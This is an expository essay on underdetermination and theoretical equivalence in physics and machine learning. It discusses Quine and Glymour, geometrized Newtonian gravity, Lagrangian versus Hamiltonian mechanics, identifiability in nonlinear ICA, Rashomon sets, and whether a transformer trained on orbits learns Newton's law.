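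The classifiers used unfamiliar cues to sort pictures into "dog", "cat" and other classes that people had chosen, so even the real patterns don't amount to a second way of dividing up the world. Similarly, two birdwatchers can agree about which species there are even if one identifies birds by plumage and the other by song. To find a rival way of dividing up the world, researchers would have to look at the categories a network forms when nobody has supplied the labels.

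## The view that differing descriptions can be one theory in different forms

Some apparent rivals are one theory written in two ways. The 1729 English translation of Newton's *Principia* contains the same physics as the Latin original. Philosophers call two formulations theoretically equivalent when they amount to the same claims about the world, including its unobservable parts. In the 1920s, physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one using waves and the other matrices, and John von Neumann argued that they were equivalent. If many supposed rivals are like this, there is less underdetermination than there seems to be, because a choice between them is only a choice of notation.

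The philosopher John Norton thinks this is the normal situation. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, summarises his argument. To show that two theories agree on every possible observation, we need a systematic way to match any description in one theory with a description in the other. Norton holds that theories matched this closely are either the same theory or differ because one contains something superfluous, which is a reason to prefer the other. Not everyone agrees, and the answer depends largely on what kind of match is needed for two theories to count as one.

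### Exchanging "electron" and "molecule"

Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a formulation of physics. The result contradicts the original, since it implies, for instance, that a glass of water contains electrons made of atoms. But if neither word appears in reports of observations, both versions make the same predictions. Quine commented, in a passage Adeel quotes, that an ordinary person would call the difference terminological, though someone else might insist, "however perversely", that the two versions give conflicting accounts of how molecules behave.

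Quine agreed with the ordinary person. He concluded that sameness of theory must be "stronger than empirical equivalence and weaker than logical equivalence". Under his proposed test, two formulations express one theory if they are empirically equivalent and translating the basic terms of one can make it logically equivalent to the other. In this case, the translation just reverses the exchange.

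In *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson use very small theories to show that Quine's test is too generous. Let P and Q be two unobservable properties. The longer theory is that exactly one thing exists and that it has both P and Q. The shorter theory is that exactly one thing exists and that it has P. If we translate "P" in the shorter theory as "P and Q", we get the longer theory, so the two pass Quine's test. Yet the longer theory implies that the thing has Q, while the shorter one leaves this open. Quine should also have required that translating a sentence into the other theory and back gives something equivalent to the original.

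### Definitional equivalence

Clark Glymour had proposed a better criterion in the 1970s, borrowed from logic. Suppose that theories T₁ and T₂ have no terms in common. We add to T₁ a definition of every term of T₂, using only T₁'s vocabulary. A definition of a property p has the form

for every x, p(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ is some expression in T₁'s vocabulary. We then add to T₂ a definition of every term of T₁ in the same way. The theories are definitionally equivalent if there are definitions that make exactly the same sentences provable from both enlarged theories. Definitions only provide new words for what a theory already implies, so if the enlarged theories match, the originals had the same content.

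Barrett and Halvorson's example is the theory of groups, which covers systems such as the integers under addition. One formulation has a symbol for the element that changes nothing (here, 0). Another has a symbol for inverses, so that the inverse of 5 is −5. In the first, we can define the inverse of x as the number that gives 0 when added to x, and in the second, we can define 0 as the sum of any number and its inverse. With these definitions added, the same theorems follow from both formulations.

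The electron and molecule case also passes if we first respell the two words in one version as "electron*" and "molecule*". We can then define "electron*" as "molecule" and "molecule*" as "electron". Without the respelling, the two versions use the same words in contradictory ways, and no definition can reconcile them.

This criterion is too strict in some cases, because a definition can introduce a new word but not a new kind of object. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, study a looser relation that lets us build new kinds of objects out of old ones. Under this looser relation, the two ways of counting the objects in Putnam's world of three atoms belong to one theory. From three atoms we can form 27 ordered triples, if we allow repeats. If we count triples with the same atoms as one object, we get the seven objects of the larger count. So someone who counts three objects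 can define all seven, and someone who counts seven can pick out the atoms as the objects with no smaller parts.

However, a formal relation is not enough to make two theories the same. Lawrence Sklar objected to Glymour that theories have subject matter as well as form. The mathematics that describes a grain of pollen jiggling in water also describes share prices. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout preserves every theorem but turns a theory of pollen into a theory of the stock market. The translation must therefore also preserve what the terms refer to, or at least the predictions.

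### Why agreement on observations is not enough

Some philosophers in the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, including Hans Reichenbach, thought that none of this was necessary. If only testable claims are meaningful, then two theories that agree on every testable claim agree on everything meaningful, so they are the same theory.

Glymour rejected this. On his realist view, a theory includes claims about the world that go beyond its observable consequences, so two theories can share all those consequences and still contradict each other, in which case at most one is true. Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics are the best-known candidate for such a pair. Most experts think they yield the same predictions, but particles always have definite positions only in Bohmian mechanics. The theories also have different laws, and few people regard them as two notations for one theory.

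Glymour also thought that evidence could support one of two empirically equivalent theories better than the other, partly because one might explain more. Van Fraassen, in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, replied that explanatory power isn't a reason to believe a theory. Suppose a theory implies that a body's temperature always has the same value as the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Adding the claim that temperature *is* average kinetic energy explains why the values match, but the expanded theory can't be more likely to be true than the original, which is part of it. This is a good objection to treating explanation as evidence. It doesn't show that empirically equivalent theories always deserve equal belief, and in the case of gravity the same reasoning may favour one theory over the other.

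### Gravity with and without a force

In the usual form of Newton's theory, matter produces a gravitational potential φ, which has a value at each point of flat space. The potential is related to the density of matter ρ by Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, where G is the gravitational constant. Bodies accelerate at −∇φ, towards places where the potential is lower. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs worked out a version without a potential or a gravitational force. In this version matter curves spacetime, much as in general relativity, and a falling apple follows the straightest path through it.

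Philosophers disagree about whether this pair is one theory or two. Earman treats the curved version as a serious rival to the flat one, while Norton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, regards them as notational variants. Glymour held that they are different theories. In *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, Weatherall (2014) argues that they are the same theory on one natural understanding of Newtonian gravitation.

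The argument starts from a theorem that Andrzej Trautman published in 1965. For every flat spacetime with a potential, there is exactly one curved spacetime that has the same matter and in which bodies follow the same paths. But each curved spacetime matches many combinations of flat spacetime and potential.

For example, suppose an apple falls at 10 m/s². In the flat theory, we can attribute all of that acceleration to gravity. We could also add an extra downward pull of 2 m/s² everywhere in the universe and cancel it by changing the standard of unforced motion, so that a body with no forces on it accelerates upwards at 2 m/s² by the old standard. The apple still falls at 10 m/s², and no other motion changes either, because both adjustments affect all bodies equally. Taken literally, the flat theory distinguishes these two situations, but the curved theory does not, because it includes only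 the total acceleration.

Glymour concluded that the two theories are different, because we can't recover a unique potential from the curved spacetime and so can't define the flat theory's terms in the curved one. He added that the evidence supports the curved theory better, because the flat theory's claims about the potential go beyond what the motions support. Van Fraassen's principle supports Glymour here if we read the flat theory as the curved one plus a claim about how to divide the total. David Zaret objected that the two theories are equally well tested once we include electrical phenomena. Spirtes and Glymour (1982), in *Space-Time and Synonymy*, replied that this is true only of extended versions of the theories, and that those versions pass Glymour's test for being the same theory anyway.

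Weatherall objects that the test also separates formulations that physicists treat as one theory. We can describe electromagnetism by the field or by a vector potential from which we calculate the field. Many potentials give the same field, so the translation isn't unique, and by Glymour's test they are two theories. But physicists use the formulations interchangeably, because they regard potentials that give the same field as representing the same situation. Changing from one such potential to another is called a gauge transformation.

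He therefore proposes a looser criterion, categorical equivalence. We represent each theory by its models (the possible situations it allows) and the changes to them that make no physical difference. Two theories are equivalent if we can translate between their models in a way that preserves both the predictions and the pattern of these changes. Translating a model into the other theory and back may produce a different model, as long as the two differ only by such a change. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks this as the weakest of the four main formal criteria, below Morita, definitional and logical equivalence.

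Whether the two forms of gravity meet this criterion depends on how we understand the flat theory. They are inequivalent if a uniform extra pull makes a real difference, but equivalent if it is only a gauge transformation, like a change of vector potential. Weatherall leans towards treating it as gauge. No observation could detect the difference, and treating it as real leads to contradictions in a universe filled evenly with matter. If matter is confined to a finite region and the gravitational field must fade to nothing far away, there can be no uniform extra pull, and the theories are equivalent even by a stricter criterion.

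Someone who treats the extra pull as gauge also gives up a fixed standard of unaccelerated motion, and keeps only a standard of rotation. They no longer claim that spacetime is flat in the full sense, so they aren't committed to its being both flat and curved. Applying the formal criterion shows that Glymour and Weatherall disagree about whether a difference that no motion could reveal is part of Newton's theory, but it doesn't settle whether to treat the pull as gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes add that surplus structure can't always be removed, and that removing it turns rivals into variants of one theory only on strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning.

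### Two ways to describe a spring

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics look like an easier case. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with displacement x and velocity v, has kinetic energy T = ½mv² and potential energy V = ½kx².

In the Lagrangian formulation we take the difference of the energies,

L = T − V = ½mv² − ½kx²,

and apply the Euler–Lagrange equation, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x. The left side is the rate of change of mv, which is the mass times the acceleration a. The right side is −kx. So ma = −kx.

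In the Hamiltonian formulation we replace velocity with momentum, p = mv, and take the sum of the energies,

H = T + V = p²/2m + ½kx².

Hamilton's equations are dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx. The first means that p is m times the velocity, so the second becomes ma = −kx again. In both formulations, a mass released from rest at x₀ moves as x = x₀ cos(ωt), where ω = √(k/m). With m = 1 kg and k = 4 N/m, it completes a cycle about every 3.1 seconds. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that both formulations are equivalent to Newton's equations for any number of particles whose forces come from a potential.

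North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are different theories. Each represents the possible states of a system as points in an abstract space, and North holds that the two spaces have different geometry. The Lagrangian space has a notion of distance, while the Hamiltonian space has a weaker structure, roughly a notion of area. North concludes that Hamiltonian mechanics is the more fundamental description because it needs less structure. Curiel (2011) agrees that the geometries differ but concludes instead that classical systems have exactly the structure of the Lagrangian formulation and none of the structure specific to the Hamiltonian one.

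A result by Thomas Barrett suggests why they can't agree. As *Hamiltonian Privilege* reports it, the formulations are categorically equivalent if we build the Hamiltonian space out of positions and momenta and can always convert velocities to momenta and back, as with the spring, but not if we allow Hamiltonian mechanics its more general form, which doesn't need positions and momenta. For example, the state of an idealised spin is just the direction it points in, so its possible states form a sphere, which we can't divide into positions and momenta in the required way.

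For the spring, p = mv is enough to translate fully between the two formulations, so a physicist who prefers one doesn't seem to be right or wrong about anything. The formulations may still suggest different generalisations, and one could be easier to learn than the other. Researchers have begun to test whether one is easier to learn, using networks that can learn either.

### Networks with different weights and the same function

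Some differences between trained networks are plainly notational. Take a network with one input x and three hidden units that use the function tanh:

f(x) = b₁ tanh(w₁x + c₁) + b₂ tanh(w₂x + c₂) + b₃ tanh(w₃x + c₃).

The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so we can rearrange the units in 3! = 6 ways. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the signs of a unit's w, c and b without changing its contribution. For example, 2 tanh(3x + 1) equals −2 tanh(−3x − 1) for every x. Doing this for any of the three units gives 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, so 6 × 8 = 48 settings of the weights compute the same function. With ten units, about 3.7 billion settings do.

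This is another case of Quine's exchange of terms. One researcher's unit 1 is another's unit 3 with its sign reversed, and nothing else differs. Counting distinct weight settings will therefore overestimate the number of different models, and comparing two networks unit by unit, in the order the computer lists them, may show a difference where there is none.

Héctor Sussmann proved in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992) that the function computed by a network of this kind fixes its weights up to order and sign, as long as none of its hidden units is redundant. This is an example of identifiability, which means that the data and stated assumptions determine a model uniquely, or up to a harmless change such as relabelling. Other designs have more freedom. If a unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, we can double its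 incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the function, so infinitely many settings are equivalent.

### When the data fix the hidden variables

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes. Psychologists, for instance, explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. In the simplest such model,

x = Az,

where x is the list of observed scores, z is the list of latent variables, and the matrix A gives the effect of each latent variable on each score. Suppose the latent variables are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), each with mean 0 and variance 1.

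Now let R be any rotation, and define new latent variables z′ = Rz and a new matrix A′ = ARᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Then

A′z′ = ARᵀRz = Az = x,

so the new model produces exactly the same scores. The new latent variables are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1, because a cloud of such points is round and looks the same after any rotation. No amount of data on x can favour one model over the other. With two abilities, a rotation of 45 degrees turns "verbal" and "numerical" into (verbal + numerical)/√2 and (verbal − numerical)/√2, which we might call overall ability and a leaning towards words. A psychologist with either pair can calculate the other.

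The freedom almost vanishes if the latent variables are not Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. The four possible outcomes are the corners of a square. A 45-degree rotation moves them to (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The new variables are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't, so we can rule out this rotation. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the variables independent, and those just change their order and signs.

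Pierre Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, A New Concept?* (1994) established the general result that the data determine the sources up to order and scale if the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and A is invertible. The scale stays free because doubling a source and halving its effects leaves the data unchanged. Engineers use this result to separate the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones.

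However, the result depends on the mixing being linear, and neural networks are useful largely because they are nonlinear. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen considered x = f(z), where f is any smooth, invertible function. They proved that independence alone then leaves infinitely many solutions, which differ in far more than order and scale.

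We can construct two independent latent variables that account for the coach's measurements of height and arm span. The first is a person's percentile for height, and the second is their percentile for arm span among people of exactly that height. The two are independent because a person's rank among people of their own height gives no information about the height itself, and together they determine both measurements. But the coach could also begin with arm span and rank height among people with the same arm span. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, and the method works however the data came about, so its success is no evidence that either pair is real.

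Later theorems restore identifiability by adding assumptions, usually of one of two kinds. The first is that we also observe another variable that affects the sources. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka, in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), used sources whose statistics change over time, and trained a network to classify observations by the stretch of time they came from. Khemakhem and colleagues generalised the approach in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020). If the sources are Gaussian within each condition, and their means and variances change between conditions, their theorem requires at least 2n + 1 sufficiently varied conditions for n sources, so three sources need at least seven. The sources must also be independent within each condition, and the mixing must not lose information.

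The other way is to restrict the mixing or the sources themselves. Zheng, Ng and Zhang, in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), assume that each source affects only some of the observed variables, in a pattern distinctive enough to single it out. Kivva and colleagues, in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information* (2022), assume that the latent variables form Gaussian clusters and that f is made of linear pieces. Their basic result fixes the latent variables only up to a linear map and a shift, so a rotation is still possible. In each case the guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true of whatever produced the data, and researchers often can't check this independently. (Whether a single network has a unique explanation is a separate question, since there researchers can inspect the whole mechanism.)

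Similar theorems exist for networks not designed to recover hidden sources. Roeder, Metz and Kingma studied a broad family of models that includes many language models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). They showed that if two networks in this family assign exactly the same probabilities, and the data are varied enough, their internal representations are related by a linear map. But members of a Rashomon set only perform similarly. Nielsen and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models in this family can assign nearly the same probabilities and still have very different representations.

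### Where translation runs out

Two models can also differ in real ways even when a dictionary translates between them. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, passing through 3, 6, 10 and so on, while the other calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both give 5,050, and they would also agree if 100 were replaced with any other whole number. We can write a formula for the first program's running totals, but the second program never computes them. The programs are therefore equivalent in the function they compute but not in how they work, which is what mechanistic interpretability investigates.

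Latent variables raise the same problem once people treat them as causes. As summaries of test scores, verbal and numerical ability are interchangeable with overall ability and a leaning towards words, because formulas convert each pair into the other. But if a grammar course improved only verbal ability, it would change both overall ability and the leaning. A psychologist who claimed that overall ability and the leaning were the pair one could change separately would be making a different claim about people, and the formulas would not make that claim true.

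Many members of a Rashomon set differ even more than this. The coach's height-only equation can't be relabelled to give the one that uses only arm span, because two people of the same height can have different arm spans. The two equations therefore sometimes predict different distances for the same throw, and the coach could measure the actual distance.

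## The view that further evidence will separate the rivals

The coach could find people whose arms are unusually long or short for their height, measure their throws, and reject at least one of the two equations. Many philosophers expect something similar of rival scientific theories. Two theories that tie on the evidence available today may not tie on evidence gathered later. These philosophers don't claim that every tie will end, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who calls one permanent.

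### Why a tie may not last

Laudan and Leplin (1991) make the best-known case for the view in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*. They start from three claims that few philosophers dispute. What counts as observable depends on the instruments and knowledge of the time. A theory usually yields observable predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem said. And those assumptions change, because scientists abandon some and add others.

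To show that two theories are empirically equivalent, we need to know their observable consequences. These must include what each theory predicts together with auxiliary assumptions, because that is mostly how scientists test theories. The list of consequences grows whenever a new instrument makes something observable or a new assumption allows a further prediction, and it shrinks when scientists give up an assumption they had relied on. So two theories can be empirically equivalent only relative to the science of a particular time, and later discoveries may separate them.

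Laudan and Leplin trace the idea of empirical equivalence to the competition between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, and Copernicus's. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. No sixteenth-century instrument could detect the shift, but Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838.

Further evidence seems unable to separate the rivals in van Fraassen's example, because Newton's laws imply that no mechanical experiment can reveal a constant velocity of the whole universe. Laudan and Leplin reply by imagining a new particle, the "bason", which absolute motion produces. If the universe were moving, physicists could measure its speed by counting basons. Someone who believed the universe was at rest could make the same predictions by supposing that basons appear spontaneously. They would have to set the rate to fit the observations, whereas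 the theory of a moving universe explains it. Laudan and Leplin admit that such repairs are available whenever the new phenomenon depends on a mechanical quantity.

Their remaining reply is that the tie rests on Newton's laws, which could be wrong. Those laws did turn out to be wrong, but relativity made absolute velocity no easier to detect. So the example supports only the claim that scientists *may* have to withdraw a judgement of equivalence. *Equivalencia empírica y subdeterminación en las teorías físicas* goes further, arguing that we have to treat every case as transient because we can never know that two theories are equivalent in the absolute sense. This is sensible as advice to keep looking, but our not knowing that a tie is permanent is no evidence that it is temporary.

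### Support from evidence that a theory does not predict

Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories could agree on every observation and still not be equally well supported. Their main example is continental drift, the theory that every region of the earth's surface once had a different latitude and longitude. The theory implies both that regional climates have changed and that iron-bearing rocks of different ages in the same region point towards the magnetic pole in different ways. In the 1950s and 1960s, geologists found strong evidence of the magnetic differences. This evidence supported the drift theory and therefore the claim about climate, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

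Suppose someone had proposed another account of past climates, with the same observable consequences as the drift theory's account but no connection to drift. The magnetic evidence would not have supported it. In general, if a broader theory implies only one of two empirically equivalent hypotheses, evidence for the broader theory can favour that hypothesis.

They add that a correct prediction may provide no support. If someone with a cold drinks coffee, the cold will go away after several days, as the hypothesis that coffee cures colds predicts, but it would have gone away without the coffee. They conclude that if a theory can be supported by evidence that isn't among its observable consequences, and can have true observable consequences that don't support it, then sharing all observable consequences doesn't make two theories equally credible.

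The argument assumes that evidence for a theory also supports whatever the theory implies, which isn't always true. Suppose I draw a card from a full pack and tell you that it is red. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/26. If it is the ace of hearts, it must be an ace, but the chance of an ace is still 1/13. Laudan and Leplin know of difficulties like this and regard the principle as "fundamentally sound". The principle is plausible for continental drift, where one process would produce both the magnetic and the climatic changes, whereas being an ace has nothing to do with being a heart.

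The defender of a rival can dispute whether a broader theory really connects its parts in this way, and scientists may never find a suitable broader theory. Laudan and Leplin wrote that underdetermination, so far as it depends on empirical equivalence, "stands refuted", but they described a way to break only some ties. Leplin defended a similar position in a 1997 book, relying on scientists' ability to confirm auxiliary assumptions independently. A later paper with the same title as the 1991 one, *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, objects that Leplin wants to use only the auxiliary assumptions that fit theories already confirmed. If so, established theories start with an advantage.

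### Whole systems, and the shape of space

One response to Laudan and Leplin is that if changes in auxiliary assumptions can break a tie, we can include those assumptions in each theory and compare complete systems of belief about the world, as Quine did. Nothing then remains outside the systems to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as fairly standard, but also notes that quick examples like van Fraassen's make ties between whole systems less plausible than ties between single theories. Nobody has written down one complete system, let alone two that tie. Acuña (2014) argues in *Artificial examples of empirical equivalence* that such systems pose no threat to the choice between theories.

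A simpler response accepts that further evidence may separate any given pair of rivals. The problem persists if a theory has *some* equivalent rival whenever we ask whether to believe it, even if the rival is different each time. It is hard to show that there usually is one, and the easy ways of constructing rivals produce the kind that Kyle Stanford dismissed as idle additions or as ordinary scepticism.

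Earman's example from general relativity is more serious. Einstein's equations describe how spacetime curves near each point, but they only partly determine its overall shape. A flat sheet of paper and the same sheet rolled into a tube have the same geometry in every small patch, and an ant could tell them apart only by walking all the way round the tube. Space might similarly go on forever or close up on itself. If its expansion keeps accelerating, light from beyond a certain distance will never reach us. A space that closes up far beyond that distance will look the same to every observer as one that never does.

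Better telescopes would not help, because general relativity itself implies that the necessary signals never reach us. Laudan and Leplin could reply that general relativity might be replaced by a theory that links the overall shape of space to something we can measure nearby. That is possible, but it would be odd to call the tie transient because our best theory of space might be false in this particular way.

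Earman thought that a few such cases were enough to raise the worry that only a lack of imagination keeps us from seeing many more, though he allowed that his argument left open how far the problem extends. Kitcher had the opposite reaction. He demanded an actual rival and promised that if someone produced one, "we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious to threaten our confidence". Similarly, a doctor who recognises measles doesn't withhold the diagnosis just because some disease that nobody has described might cause the same rash. Kitcher's policy is reasonable if people can usually think of the serious rivals when there are any.

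### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists usually can't think of all the serious rivals to a theory. In 1850, nobody had conceived of a serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity, yet general relativity would have accounted for everything astronomers had observed by then. Stanford finds the same pattern in the shifts from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', then to Newton's, and then to today's. Each time, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported the radically different theory that later replaced it, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that our own best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

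Stanford claims that ties between rival theories are temporary but keep recurring, so there is probably one whenever we have to decide what to believe. The tied theories need not be empirically equivalent. Newton's mechanics and general relativity make different predictions, and scientists did eventually separate them. Stanford can therefore agree with Laudan and Leplin that further evidence will separate the rivals and still deny that this entitles anyone to believe the current theory.

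The argument's strength depends on how closely present scientists resemble past ones, and Stanford himself says the historical record is fallible evidence. Modern science has far more people looking for alternatives than Aristotle's followers had, but they train in similar ways and may share blind spots. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky describe two further responses. The first is that the problem affects only theories that scientists accept by eliminating the alternatives. The second is to believe only the central parts of a theory, which are likely to survive its replacement. They consider the second a retreat and propose looking for the missing alternatives instead.

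Spelda and Stritecky suggest that people overlook possibilities partly because of how human minds work, and that a learning system might explore them differently. They recommend generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator classifies examples as real or artificial. Both improve until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance. The generator may then produce realistic examples of things that nobody has observed, from what they call the "left out regions" of the space of possibilities. Spelda and Stritecky argue that if scientists took these possibilities into account when building a theory, later observations would be less likely to favour an alternative.

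Spelda and Stritecky do not intend this approach for empirically equivalent theories, which no new phenomenon could separate. They also describe ways it could fail. A generator may keep producing a few types of example and miss the rest. A complicated program has too many possible paths for anyone to test thoroughly, so scientists have to judge afterwards whether its output is reliable.

A more basic difficulty is that a generator learns to produce things that resemble its training data. Most of their examples come from cosmology and particle physics, where researchers had trained generators to replace slow simulations. One network produced maps of hydrogen in the universe about 100,000 times as fast as the simulations it had learned from. But those simulations assumed an accepted theory, so the new maps showed further possibilities within that theory. A generator trained on real observations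 would likewise be trained to produce things like them, whereas an unconceived theory matters most where it predicts something unlike them. A collection of possible observations is also not a theory. In the most promising example, Erbin and Krippendorf trained a network to generate new physical models, but all the models belonged to one known class. This method may well find rivals that people have missed, but only within a family of theories that somebody has already conceived.

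### Which ties more data can break

With fitted models, the rivals are already available, so the remaining question is what evidence, if any, would separate them. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data from theories that share all their observable consequences, and argues that fitting the same data doesn't make two theories equally well supported. In most Rashomon ties, the models at best fit the same data, without sharing all their observable consequences. Parikh sorts the causes of these ties into three groups, which differ in what would remove them.

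The statistical causes of ties between models are noise and a shortage of data. Parikh cites a standard result that limits how far a model's error on a sample is likely to be from its error in the whole population. This limit is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of data points and d measures how flexible the class of models is, so four times as much data halves it. Ties with these causes are transient in the philosophers' sense, and more data of the same kind is enough to break them.

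Ties with structural causes persist however much data of the same kind we collect. Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more also sleep better, but that the link disappears when we compare people in the same mood. Exercise might improve people's mood, which then helps them sleep. Or a good mood might make people both exercise more and sleep better. Both explanations fit the survey and, as with the video games, separating them would take an experiment. If researchers told randomly chosen people to exercise, their sleep would improve only if exercise affected mood. An unobserved variable can also create such a tie, and measuring it might break the tie. Without a suitable experiment or measurement, researchers have to add an assumption that the data can't test. Economists call the study of what the data can still establish in such cases partial identification.

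A structural tie is permanent in the philosophers' sense only if no experiment or new measurement could break it. The tie over exercise is transient in that sense, because other evidence could break it even though surveys can't. Some of Parikh's structural cases, such as networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, aren't rival accounts at all.

Parikh also counts a loss with several equally low minima as a structural cause. More data won't make the minima unequal. But if two of the resulting models disagree about particular people, enough data about those people would show that at least one model is wrong about them, so the tie is not permanent.

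Procedural causes lie in how people train and choose models. Different starting weights lead to different networks, and researchers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Restricting the class of models can also create ties by excluding the true model and leaving several about equally bad approximations. The lasso, a form of regression that drops many of its variables, picks one from a group of closely correlated variables more or less arbitrarily, so it might keep height for one sample of throwers and arm span for another.

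| Source of the tie | What would break it | Type of underdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, or noisy data | More data of the same kind | Transient |
| An unobserved variable or unknown direction of cause | An experiment, a new measurement or an added assumption | Transient if such evidence is possible, otherwise permanent |
| Hidden units in a different order | Nothing, and nothing needs to | None: the models are equivalent |
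| Limits of the training method | A better search or a wider class | Often none: the data may already favour one model |

The last row partly resembles Stanford's argument. The usual method of growing a decision tree chooses one split at a time without looking ahead. Parikh reports that Xin and colleagues found this method rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set that their exhaustive search identifies. An analyst who used only the usual method would not know that many better trees existed, even though the evidence already supported them.

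### How noise leads to large Rashomon sets

Noise makes similar models hard to compare. Parikh describes four steps, proposed by Semenova and colleagues, through which noisy outcomes can also lead to a large Rashomon ratio.

Noise first makes the measured error vary more between samples. Suppose a model always predicts people's true outcomes correctly, but each recorded outcome has a probability q of being wrong. For a sample of n people, the standard deviation of the model's measured error rate is √(q(1 − q)/n). With 1,000 people, this is zero if the records are perfect, about 0.9 percentage points if q is 10%, and about 1.4 points if q is 30%.

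As a result, the model that does best on the sample is more likely to have done so by luck, and to do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this gap and choose a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, which can't fit the noise so closely. Simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios.

A larger ratio need not mean more good models. If 50 out of 1,000 shallow trees are good, the ratio is 5%. If 5,000 out of a million deeper trees are good, the ratio is 0.5%, though there are a hundred times as many good trees. The route also depends on analysts deciding to switch to a simpler class, so it doesn't fit neatly into one of Parikh's three groups. With much more data, they could return to the richer class. If the outcomes contain no noise and follow a complicated rule, simple models may fit noticeably worse and there may be much less of a tie.

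### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and 39 colleagues tested how much models with similar scores can differ in other behaviour. They examined systems for classifying images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting clinical risk. For each system, they trained several versions on the same data, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the versions did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, which measured behaviour that the ordinary score did not. For example, they pixelated images, changed the gender of pronouns, or used scans from a different type of camera.

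D'Amour reports in *Revisiting Rashomon* that the versions differed much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Even the arbitrary choice of random starting weights substantially affected an image classifier's performance on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues called the problem underspecification, because the training data and the score do not determine these aspects of the model's behaviour.

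Parikh cites this study under both structural and procedural causes, which seems right. The starting weights determine which version we get, so the immediate cause is procedural. But more data of the same kind might not include pixelated images either, and training would then not favor a version that handles them well. Adding data from the new conditions would favor such a version.

Breiman's remedy of averaging many models doesn't fully solve this problem. D'Amour and colleagues found that an average sometimes did better on stress tests, but could do worse than the best single version when the versions varied a lot. They compare this to averaging contradictory causal models that all fit the data, which rarely gives the right answer. They recommend more precise requirements, constraints based on knowledge of the subject, and better data collection.

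More recent experiments show that the source of randomness in training affects both the size of a Rashomon set and how much its members disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports on pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The tasks included recognising digits, clothing and everyday objects. Changing the starting weights often produced a wider range of accuracy, so fewer networks came close enough to the best to belong to the Rashomon set, but the ones that did belong disagreed with each other more often about individual cases. Changing the data order or the dropout generally gave larger Rashomon sets whose members agreed more. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how different its members are.

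### A network trained on planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary orbits because their true account is known, which isn't the case for most data. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts the planet's position very accurately. Newton's laws yield these ellipses and also apply to tides, comets and falling apples. The paper tests whether a network trained only to predict positions also learns something like Newton's laws.

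They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

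They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None contained the inverse square. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

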